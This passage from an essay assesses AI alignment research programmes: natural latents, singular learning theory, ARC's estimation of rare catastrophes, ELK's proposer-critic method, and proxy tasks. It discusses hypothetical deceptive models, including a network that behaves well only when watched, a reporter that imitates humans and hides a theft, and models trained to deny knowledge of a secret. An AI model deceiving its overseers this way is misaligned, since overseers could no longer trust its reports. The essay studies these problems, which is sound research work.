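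Researchers who study natural latents expect trained systems to contain them for two reasons. A system that must predict one thing from another through a narrow channel will tend to keep only what mediates between them, and a system that must cope with missing inputs will tend to rely on information it can get from several inputs. Both expectations could be wrong, and the usual evidence for them is indirect. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported that as vision and language models grow, they increasingly agree about which things are similar to each other. This fits the expectations, but it does not show that the models' representations meet either condition for a natural latent. A direct test would train several networks separately on data with a known natural latent and check whether they all represent it.

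One difficulty is that many pairs of things have no natural latent. Suppose two weather stations each report rain on half of all days and agree on 90 per cent of them. Every combination of reports sometimes occurs, so the only variable that each station determines exactly is a constant, and a constant cannot explain why they agree. If Λ is the first station's report, mediation holds, but knowing the second station's report still leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about Λ, out of a possible 1. Wentworth and Lorell could fairly reply that the world usually supplies more than two stations. If a hundred stations make independent errors, any fifty of them reveal the true weather almost perfectly. But then whether a natural latent exists depends on how one divides up the world, and it is far from clear which division would produce one that corresponds to "honest".

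The assumption that both agents make the same predictions is also awkward, since a very capable AI would presumably predict better than people. *Natural Latents* partly answers this by comparing an old scientific theory with its replacement. The two need to agree only about the parts of the world that the old theory predicted correctly. Even then, people would have to find out which words refer to which latents.

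The theorem has some value for ruling out designs, because it shows that there is no general guarantee that every concept in an AI can be translated. But engineers already suspected this, and the theorem does not provide a way to find a natural latent inside a particular network. So far the programme has mainly stated a known difficulty much more exactly.

### Singular learning theory

Two networks can do equally well in training for different reasons. One might always report its mistakes, and another only when somebody is likely to check. Researchers who apply singular learning theory to alignment, many of them connected with the nonprofit Timaeus, want to know which kind of solution training favours and when a network's internal structure changes. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory for other purposes.

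Its central formula gives the free energy of a region of possible networks, approximately

F = nL + λ log n,

where n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss of the best network in the region, and λ is the learning coefficient. A Bayesian learner gives each region a weight proportional to e^(−F), so it prefers low free energy.

The coefficient λ measures how precisely the weights have to be set. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) explains that the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks like ε^λ. If a network has a single weight w and its loss is w², the loss stays below 0.0001 only while w is between −0.01 and 0.01. The width of this range is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the range is ten times as wide and λ is 1/4. When the data determine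 all d weights of a network in the ordinary way, λ is d/2, and every direction that the data leave undetermined lowers λ.

The formula implies that a learner may suddenly switch from one kind of solution to another. Suppose region A has a loss of 0.30 and a λ of 20, while region B has a loss of 0.29 and a λ of 60.

| Training examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Preferred region |
|---|---|---|---|
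| 10,000 | 3,184 | 3,453 | A |
| 100,000 | 30,230 | 29,691 | B |

The learner prefers the simpler solution until it has seen about 43,000 examples, and then moves to the more accurate one.

Mathematicians can calculate λ exactly only for fairly simple models. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only bounds, even for networks far smaller than a language model. Researchers therefore estimate λ. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) describes a method in which they let the trained weights move at random, with a pull back towards the starting point, and measure how much the loss rises, since a small rise means a low λ.

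Much of the early evidence came from matching these estimates to known events. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues found that changes in λ marked stages in the training of a small language model, which learned first which words tend to follow each other and later how to continue a repeated pattern. Others estimated λ separately for different parts of a model and used the estimates to track how the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words, specialized. These results are interesting, but an estimate that changes several times during training will coincide with some event even if the two are unrelated.

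Later work tested the theory in ways that it could have failed. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* compared λ with how far one can compress a language model, for instance by storing its weights less precisely, before its performance suffers, and found the two closely related. *Patterning* (2026) used the theory to influence what networks learn. In a task about whether brackets balance, several algorithms reach perfect accuracy on the training data. The researchers used the theory to predict which changes to the data would favour one algorithm over another, and the networks learned the intended one. They also sped up or delayed the appearance of a known circuit in a small language model.

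Joar Skalse made the best-known criticism in 2023. Watanabe's theorems describe an ideal Bayesian learner with a lot of data, whereas people train networks by gradient descent. Even for the ideal learner, a preference for low λ does not explain why networks do well on new examples, because λ depends on how the weights encode a function. Suppose functions f and g both fit the data perfectly, and the loss near f behaves like w² while the loss near g behaves like w⁴. With 10,000 examples, the learner prefers g by a factor of about 10,000^(1/4), or 10. If the encodings are swapped, it prefers f by the same factor. The formula holds in both cases, so it can't explain why one function would do better than the other on new examples.

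Skalse's argument is correct, and defenders of the theory have largely replied that they do not need it to explain generalization by itself. They use λ to detect structure and treat the resemblance between gradient descent and the Bayesian learner as a hypothesis to test. The results with brackets are a good reason to accept this reply for small networks. For large ones, however, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* points out that measurements of λ cannot by themselves show which computation has changed, and a pretrained language model has no independently identified mechanism to compare them with.

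This programme has the best record of predicting the behaviour of systems that weren't used to develop it, though it inherited a mature theory from statistics. Its results on bracket tasks have not yet been extended to deception. Nobody knows whether λ would differ between an honest network and one that behaves well only when watched, or which network's λ would be lower.

### The Alignment Research Center and the contest with sampling

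Paul Christiano, one of the advisers who had reviewed MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Its researchers start from the problem that a model's worst behaviour may be too rare for testers to see. They want to estimate the probability of catastrophe, E[C(M(x))], where M is the model, x is drawn from the range D of situations it may meet, and C is a detector that outputs 1 for a catastrophic action and 0 otherwise. If this probability is one in a billion, a million tests will almost certainly find no catastrophic action.

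The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to deduce the probabilities of very rare catastrophes from the structure of a neural network. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which an analyst discovers that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of the catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, whereas testing for the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸.

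The same post states a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. For any network with weights θ there should be an explanation π, not much longer than θ, that allows an estimator G to satisfy

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)]

in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times. The right-hand side is the error one would get by spending that time on random samples. M_θ now includes the detector, and c is a randomly chosen context. Without c, π could simply record the answer, and nobody would need to understand anything. G must also be "mechanistic", which means that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of this word, so the conjecture is not yet entirely mathematical.

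The main result so far concerns networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) follow the distribution of activity from layer to layer without running any inputs. They track its averages, its covariances and some higher-order cumulants, which measure how far it departs from a bell curve. They prove that, for networks of fixed depth, this method reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling as the width n grows. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used the more common ReLU function. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most elaborate version began to do worse than sampling.

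The method was especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. With the computation needed to draw 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of about two in a million with a relative error below 30 per cent. Drawing those samples instead would give about a 1 per cent chance of observing such an event at least once. The theory also guided the design by implying that two apparently minor corrections were essential. When the researchers removed them, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider, as predicted.

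The theorem takes the width of a network to infinity but keeps the quantity ARC wants, and the researchers then checked the result at realistic widths. In both respects it differs from the clinic with infinitely many doctors, which it may bring to mind.

ARC next invited other people to beat its method in a contest that it runs with the company AIcrowd. Entrants receive the weights of random networks and have to estimate the average activity of the final neurons within a fixed budget of arithmetic. They may use any method, including sampling. The networks in Phase 1 were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's survey written with the help of a language model, describes a team that cut the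 final-layer error of a version of ARC's method by 77 per cent. The improved version's error was still 7.94 times that of a carefully arranged form of sampling.

For Phase 2 the organizers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 deep, saying that this would make methods like ARC's more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K for a network with L hidden layers of width n, where K is the highest order of cumulant used. For K = 3, the change in shape makes that bound 512 times smaller. The theorem had only promised an advantage in networks that are wide enough for their depth, so the new networks test what ARC had claimed, although it is usually a bad sign when theorists adjust a test after doing badly on it. If sampling wins on these networks, that will be much stronger evidence against the theory than its win in Phase 1. ARC also awards a separate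 prize at its own discretion, and according to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, so only the prizes for accuracy are a fully external check.

The most serious criticism is that random networks have learned nothing, while the dangers come from what a network has learned. Studying random networks could therefore be an example of the streetlight effect. AIcrowd describes them as a base case for developing tools, and calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* illustrates the difficulty with a collection of tiny trained networks, some of which find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

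| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | Deduced the error rate almost exactly |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly matched sampling, and more or less understood the network |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Worked out what 5 of the 16 neurons do |

For the 432-parameter network, the researchers built a replacement by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time, but this did not explain the trained network. They have challenged anyone to estimate the trained network's accuracy by deduction as efficiently as by sampling. They say they would regard success on most of the larger networks in the collection as a major breakthrough, though even those are far smaller than commercial language models, which have billions of parameters.

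*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) provides a little evidence from trained language models. It compared four methods on very small models. On a one-layer model, a method from earlier ARC work, which extrapolates from the model's internal activity, had an average loss of 67, against 225 and 456 for two methods that steer random sampling towards the rare event. A newer method reduced the loss to 17, but on a two-layer model it barely beat the extrapolation method (51 against 54).

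ARC has been unusually willing to publicize doubts about its plan. In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, Hilton (2025) recommended three critical posts by a former colleague, David Matolcsi, on the difficulty of finding explanations and using them. Christiano rejoined ARC as executive director in 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* he divides the plan into two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time, and says that if it is going to fail, there is a significant probability of finding out within six to twelve months.

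This is the most definite answer to the question about obstacles, because ARC's researchers have named what is missing, set a standard they can fail to meet, and given a rough date.

### Which programmes have taken a risk

| Programme | Claim that could have failed | Result so far | Untested link to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesianism | Its agents have better worst results than ordinary learners | They did, though they were designed to | Whether an agent can learn what its user values |
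| Natural latents | Separately trained networks contain the same natural latents | Only indirect support | Whether concepts such as honesty are natural latents |
| Singular learning theory | λ predicts compressibility, and the theory can choose which algorithm a network learns | Both held, the second in small networks | Whether λ distinguishes honest networks from deceptive ones |
| ARC's estimates | Deduction beats sampling on random networks | True for wide, shallow ones; sampling won at 32 layers | Whether the method works on large trained networks |

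Singular learning theory and ARC's programme have made the riskiest predictions. ARC's record is more mixed, partly because it invited outsiders to compete against its method. A programme tested only where its researchers expected success would look better in this table but would deserve less confidence.

Natural latents come closest to restating a known difficulty. An exact restatement still has some value, because it lets other people prove things about the difficulty or find counterexamples. The approach may also be too young to have produced tests. That is harder to say of infra-Bayesianism, because Kosoy published the wider agenda in 2018 and by 2026 its results were still mostly about learning in general. Its defenders have to argue that the general theorems must come first, which may be true. ARC's current standard dates only from 2025, though its programme is older, so it is too early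 to judge how well ARC will do on trained networks.

Many theorists would object to this comparison. They would say that conceptual work should not have to make predictions yet, because researchers who must produce a testable claim every year will choose concepts that are easy to test. They can also argue that a theory may fit today's systems and fail on stronger ones.

ARC's history supports both sides of this argument. By its own account, the organization had until 2025 "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress". One of its researchers wrote that it then made its fastest progress since at least 2022, and attributed most of this to adopting a more specific goal. That suggests the earlier freedom had slowed its progress. But cumulant propagation, the central method in the new results, came from a conceptual paper that Christiano and two colleagues wrote in 2022, before ARC had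 a benchmark. If a funder had required ARC to beat sampling that year, the paper might not exist.

The defence is therefore reasonable for a few years, but theorists can say what they expect to find before they finish their theories. Wentworth and Lorell could name a kind of network that they expect to contain a natural latent, and Kosoy could name a task on which an infra-Bayesian agent should beat an ordinary one, as judged by the ordinary agent's own measure.

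## Practices meant to keep formal work tied to its problem

The only remedy von Neumann offered for a subject in trouble was a return to its source, and he did not explain how to do that. Researchers in cryptography and AI have since tried more specific practices. Most of the evidence for these practices comes from single cases, and each one takes time or restricts researchers' freedom to follow an unexpected idea to some extent.

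### Naming the decision a theorem would change

Before starting a proof, a theorist can write down a decision that somebody faces and which result would favour which choice. Suppose a clinic's manager will hire a fourth doctor if that would bring the average wait below five minutes. A theorem about four doctors could settle whether to hire, but no theorem about infinitely many doctors could. Writing down the decision would show the theorist this before they spent a year on the proof.

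Internet engineers used theorems to set a limit in TLS 1.3, the 2018 standard for encrypting web connections. They had to decide how much data two computers may encrypt before changing keys, because an attacker's chance of success grows with the amount. Atul Luykx and Kenneth Paterson had calculated the limits from existing security proofs, and the engineers based their decision on those calculations. For one common cipher, the standard allows about 24 million full-size records, or roughly 390 gigabytes, which keeps the attacker's chance near 1 in 2⁵⁷.

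The best measurements of how advance commitment affects results come from psychology, where some journals accept a study before researchers collect any data. Anne Scheel and colleagues reported in 2021 that 44 per cent of such papers confirmed their first hypothesis, against 96 per cent of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose this format for riskier hypotheses, which would explain part of the gap. Still, the gap suggests how easily people can present a result as a success when they haven't said in advance what they were looking for. A theorist who finds a use for a theorem only after proving it can do the same.

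The practice works poorly for deconfusion because nobody can say which decision a concept will change before they have the concept. But theorists could at least name a dispute they expect the concept to settle.

### Security proofs in cryptography

Cryptographers have long proved theorems for people who must act on them. Most early theorems about encryption were asymptotic. They showed that no efficient attacker could succeed once keys were long enough, but did not specify a length. In the 1990s Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway developed what they called practice-oriented provable security. In this approach, the theorist first defines what the attacker can do and what counts as a break, then designs a system around a component that engineers already use, such as a block cipher, which scrambles data in blocks of fixed size. Finally, the theorist proves that any attack on the system would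 yield an attack on the component, and calculates how much less secure the system could be than the component.

For common ways of using a cipher with n-bit blocks, an attacker who sees q blocks gains an advantage of up to roughly q²/2ⁿ⁺¹, even if the cipher itself is perfect. When q = 2³², this is one half for 64-bit blocks (about 34 gigabytes of data) and 2⁻⁶⁵ for 128-bit blocks. Bellare, Rogaway and two colleagues published bounds of this kind in 1997, but many websites went on supporting a cipher with 64-bit blocks. Almost twenty years later, in 2016, Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent demonstrated the first attack on the web that used this weakness, recovering a login cookie from about 785 gigabytes of such traffic. The American standards agency then limited that cipher to 2²⁰ blocks per set of keys, about 8 megabytes.

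Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued in *Another Look at "Provable Security"* (2007) that proofs that a cryptographic system is secure can mislead. One of their complaints is that a proof may guarantee too little security to be useful. Suppose solving the underlying mathematical problem takes 2⁸⁰ operations, and the proof turns an attack on the system into a solution that takes 2⁶⁰ times as long as the attack. The theorem then guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2²⁰ operations, or about a million. A phone can do that many in an instant, so the proof gives no reason to think the system is secure, though it may be.

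A mistaken proof can make a system less secure. In 2005 Hugo Krawczyk published HMQV, a method for two parties to agree on a key. His proof of its security seemed to make a slow check on incoming keys unnecessary. Alfred Menezes then found a mistake in the proof, along with attacks that worked without the check.

A correct proof can rest on assumptions that don't hold in practice. Theorists had proved results about SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, on the assumption that the receiver decrypts each message as a whole. Real software decrypts the length first and then waits for that many bytes. In 2009 Martin Albrecht, Paterson and Gaven Watson sent data a little at a time, watched when the other computer reacted, and recovered parts of messages. Paterson and Watson then added this way of decrypting to the security definition and proved that another version of SSH resists such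 attacks.

That repair is the best argument for Bellare and Rogaway's approach. The definition of an attacker was explicit, so critics could point to what it omitted. But they found the omission by examining working software, and an AI theorist who defines a safe agent just as carefully may have no software to examine.

### The smallest case with a known answer

Another practice is to try a theory on the simplest example whose answer everyone already knows. The shooting problem was such an example for non-monotonic logic. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2018) describes a similar one in agent foundations, in which an agent has to choose between a $5 note and a $10 note and should obviously take the $10.

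Suppose the agent knows its own program and decides by looking for proofs about what each choice would yield. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If the agent finds a proof of P, it takes the $5. In ordinary logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. So if P is provable, the agent takes the $5, the claim about the $10 is true because the agent doesn't take the $10, and P is true. This argument can be formalized in the agent's proof system, which therefore proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, it also proves P. If the agent finds this proof first, it takes the $5.

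The example takes only a few lines of logic by hand, and it exposes a fault that a general theorem about rational choice might hide. It shows that when an agent can reason about its own decision, "what would happen if I did something else" cannot simply mean an "if" statement of ordinary logic.

Small cases take little work, but theorists can adjust a theory until it passes one, as they did in the many repairs to the shooting problem. Testing variations of a case, like Davis's variations on the egg-cracking problem, makes this harder. Passing a small case is also much weaker evidence for a theory than failing one is against it. An agent that takes the $10 may still do badly when it has thousands of options and nobody has told it the prizes.

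### A proposer and a critic

When there is no machine to test, people can look for ways a proposal might fail. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu used this method in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the Alignment Research Center's 2021 report on getting an AI to reveal what it knows. A proposer suggests a way to train the AI. A critic describes a possible world, consistent with everything known, in which the training succeeds by its own measure and the AI still misleads people. The proposer then changes the method, and they repeat this until the critic can find no plausible failure.

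The report describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A second program, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The obvious proposal is to train the reporter on cases where people know the answer. The critic replies that the reporter might learn to predict what a person would conclude from the video. Such a reporter would give the same answers as an honest one throughout training, then say that the diamond was safe after a thief had put a picture of it in front of the camera.

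The proposer might next favour simpler reporters, hoping that an honest reporter is simpler than one that imitates a person. The critic then imagines an AI whose concepts are so unlike ours that translating them is more complicated than imitating a person. Each exchange took the researchers far less time than an experiment and produced a specific obstacle that other people could work on.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 and awarded $274,000 in prizes, including 32 main prizes, but none solved the problem. Outsiders could take the proposer's role, but the centre's staff still judged which counterexamples were plausible. Their judgment is a weaker external check than an experiment, because a critic can overlook a failure that would show up at once in a real network.

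The method can also be too strict. A critic who may invent any consistent world will reject training methods that would work on every network people actually build. Rejecting them is reasonable when one failure could be catastrophic and nobody can predict what future networks will be like, but it is a serious drawback if developers need something usable within a few years.

### Proxy tasks on trained models

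A team at Google DeepMind had been trying to work out in detail how neural networks compute their answers, partly with sparse autoencoders, which represent a network's activity as a small number of active features. In March 2025 the team reported testing whether these features helped to detect users with harmful intentions. A simple linear classifier did nearly perfectly, even on kinds of prompts that were not in its training data. Classifiers built on the features did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar prompts, and the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

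Neel Nanda and colleagues turned this experience into a general approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December. Researchers name the outcome they ultimately want, then choose a proxy task, something they can measure on today's models that should improve if they are making progress. They try the simplest methods first and use a complicated one only if it does better.

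*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), by Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues, provides such a task for the problem of the vault. The researchers trained language models to use a fact, such as that the user is a woman, while denying that they knew it. They then measured how often various techniques helped an auditor guess the secret. In most settings, the best technique was to write the first few words of the model's answer and let the model continue. This technique requires no theory of what happens inside the network, so it provides a simple baseline for methods based on such a theory.

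These results are good evidence that proxy tasks reveal when a sophisticated method adds nothing, but much weaker evidence that the winning method would work on a dangerous system. A model trained to keep one secret may differ greatly from one that learned to conceal things without anyone intending it. A critic could call the proxy another case of the streetlight effect, since researchers choose it largely because they can measure it. Agreeing on the proxy before anyone knows which method will win prevents researchers from choosing a task to favor a particular method, but they can still agree on the wrong task.

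### Can reviewers judge relevance beforehand?

Outside review is the most familiar safeguard, and it depends on reviewers being able to tell good research directions from bad ones before anyone follows them. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how much experienced AI safety researchers agree on which directions are good. They took 93 proposals by people in a fellowship run by the AI company Anthropic and used a language model to infer questions that might have prompted them. After adding some questions of their own, they had 45, and the model wrote three new proposals for each.

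Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four of them reading each proposal. They scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair that had discussed the same proposals.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
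|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Two people choosing at random would agree half the time. Discussion did not help overall, and only judgments that researchers still held with strong confidence afterwards clearly beat chance. The final test uses only those judgments, and only pairs whose scores differ by at least two points. Estimated agreement is 77 per cent on the resulting 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals, and 83 per cent on the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full. The 77 per cent therefore measures agreement only on the clearest cases, and a funder has to decide about the others too.

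Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed. In 17 per cent of disagreements somebody had misread the proposal, which more time would fix. More careful reading would not resolve the 23 per cent that came from different expectations, such as whether a technique would generalize, or the 21 per cent that came from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success. One commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes to read and discuss each proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. That is a fair criticism, although many real reviewers are also short of time.

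Reviewers who often disagree can still judge better than chance. Suppose each pair has a right answer and two reviewers make independent mistakes. If each is right with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If they agree 53 per cent of the time, then, each is right about 62 per cent of the time. A majority of nine such reviewers would be right about 78 per cent of the time, so a funder could gain a lot by asking more people. The gain disappears if they all make the same mistakes, which is likely when they trained in the same few places.

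Language models cannot yet reliably predict which research proposals experts will prefer. The best of those tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60 per cent of pairs, and the worst on about 41 per cent. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on pairs of proposals written for different questions, which implies that it matched the researchers on well under half of the rest. The models tended to reward a proposal for answering its question closely, although the instructions told them not to. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents, so skill at practical tasks does not guarantee that a model can make these predictions.

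Perfect agreement with experts would still not give funders what they want, because the experts only stated preferences about research that nobody carried out. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) points out that judgments of ideas often flip once somebody tries the ideas. It therefore tests models on choices made in the middle of long tasks and uses what happened later to determine the right answer. Advice from a model trained on such choices raised another model's success rate from 14.6 to 33.7 per cent.

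Both studies concern experiments or practical tasks, where ideas eventually succeed or fail. Reviewers of a formal theory usually have less to go on, so there is little reason to expect them to agree more. Open Philanthropy's advisers had weeks to study MIRI's papers and could discuss them, which is better than ten minutes alone, but they too were predicting relevance with no outcome to check their predictions against. A funder would do better to treat such predictions as rough and ask for another review once a project has produced something that could have failed. A funder that kept the first scores could also see, after some years, which reviewers had been right.

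### The case for curiosity

In *Embedded Curiosities* (2018), the last part of their series on agents that belong to the world they reason about, Demski and Garrabrant argued that constantly asking how an answer will be useful distorts the inquiry. They accepted that the danger from AI was a reason to study such agents, but worried that people would read every puzzle as describing a particular disaster that would happen if it went unsolved. They thought the puzzles were signs of a more basic confusion about what an agent is, and worth studying out of curiosity.

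Researchers who are required to explain how an idea will help have to answer in terms of existing concepts, which may be exactly what is wrong. For example, someone who assumed that an agent stands outside its world would have had trouble explaining why anybody should study how it reasons about itself. The requirement also encourages self-deception, because researchers who must justify every step will find justifications. And if experts barely agree about which proposals are promising, a rule that allows only promising work will exclude a good deal of valuable research largely at random.

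If a funder stops any project that has not visibly helped with its motivating problem within three years, the rule will probably exclude some kinds of useful work more than others, because some kinds of usefulness are much easier to show. Suppose one project has a 60 per cent chance each year of a small improvement worth 1, and another has a 3 per cent chance each year of a discovery worth 100. The second is worth five times as much per year on average (3 against 0.6), but it has only a 9 per cent chance of surviving the rule, while the first has a 94 per cent chance. Researchers who understand the rule will choose the first kind of project from the start, so a rule meant to keep them on the motivating problem would lead them to work on the parts of it that were already easy.

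However, the argument does not show that curiosity leads researchers towards the problem. The physicist in Munroe's comic was curious too. Researchers are about as absorbed by puzzles that don't matter as by ones that do, and Kosoy thought MIRI had chosen problems to suit its tools. The banknote puzzle is a good product of curiosity partly because it has a known answer against which a theory can be checked.

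A comment under *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* suggests that individual scientists should mostly ask whether they are getting closer to understanding what is happening, while outsiders watch whether problems are being solved. It adds that the scientists should occasionally ask the outsiders' question too. Nanda and colleagues similarly advise researchers doing exploratory work to choose a setting that is likely to matter, explore it freely for a fixed time, and then test what they have learned on a proxy task.

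The right length for the free period depends on the work. A few weeks may be enough to explore a trained network, but developing a new concept of agency could easily take several years. If nobody sets an end date, the researchers will usually be deciding whether to stop just after finding another interesting question.
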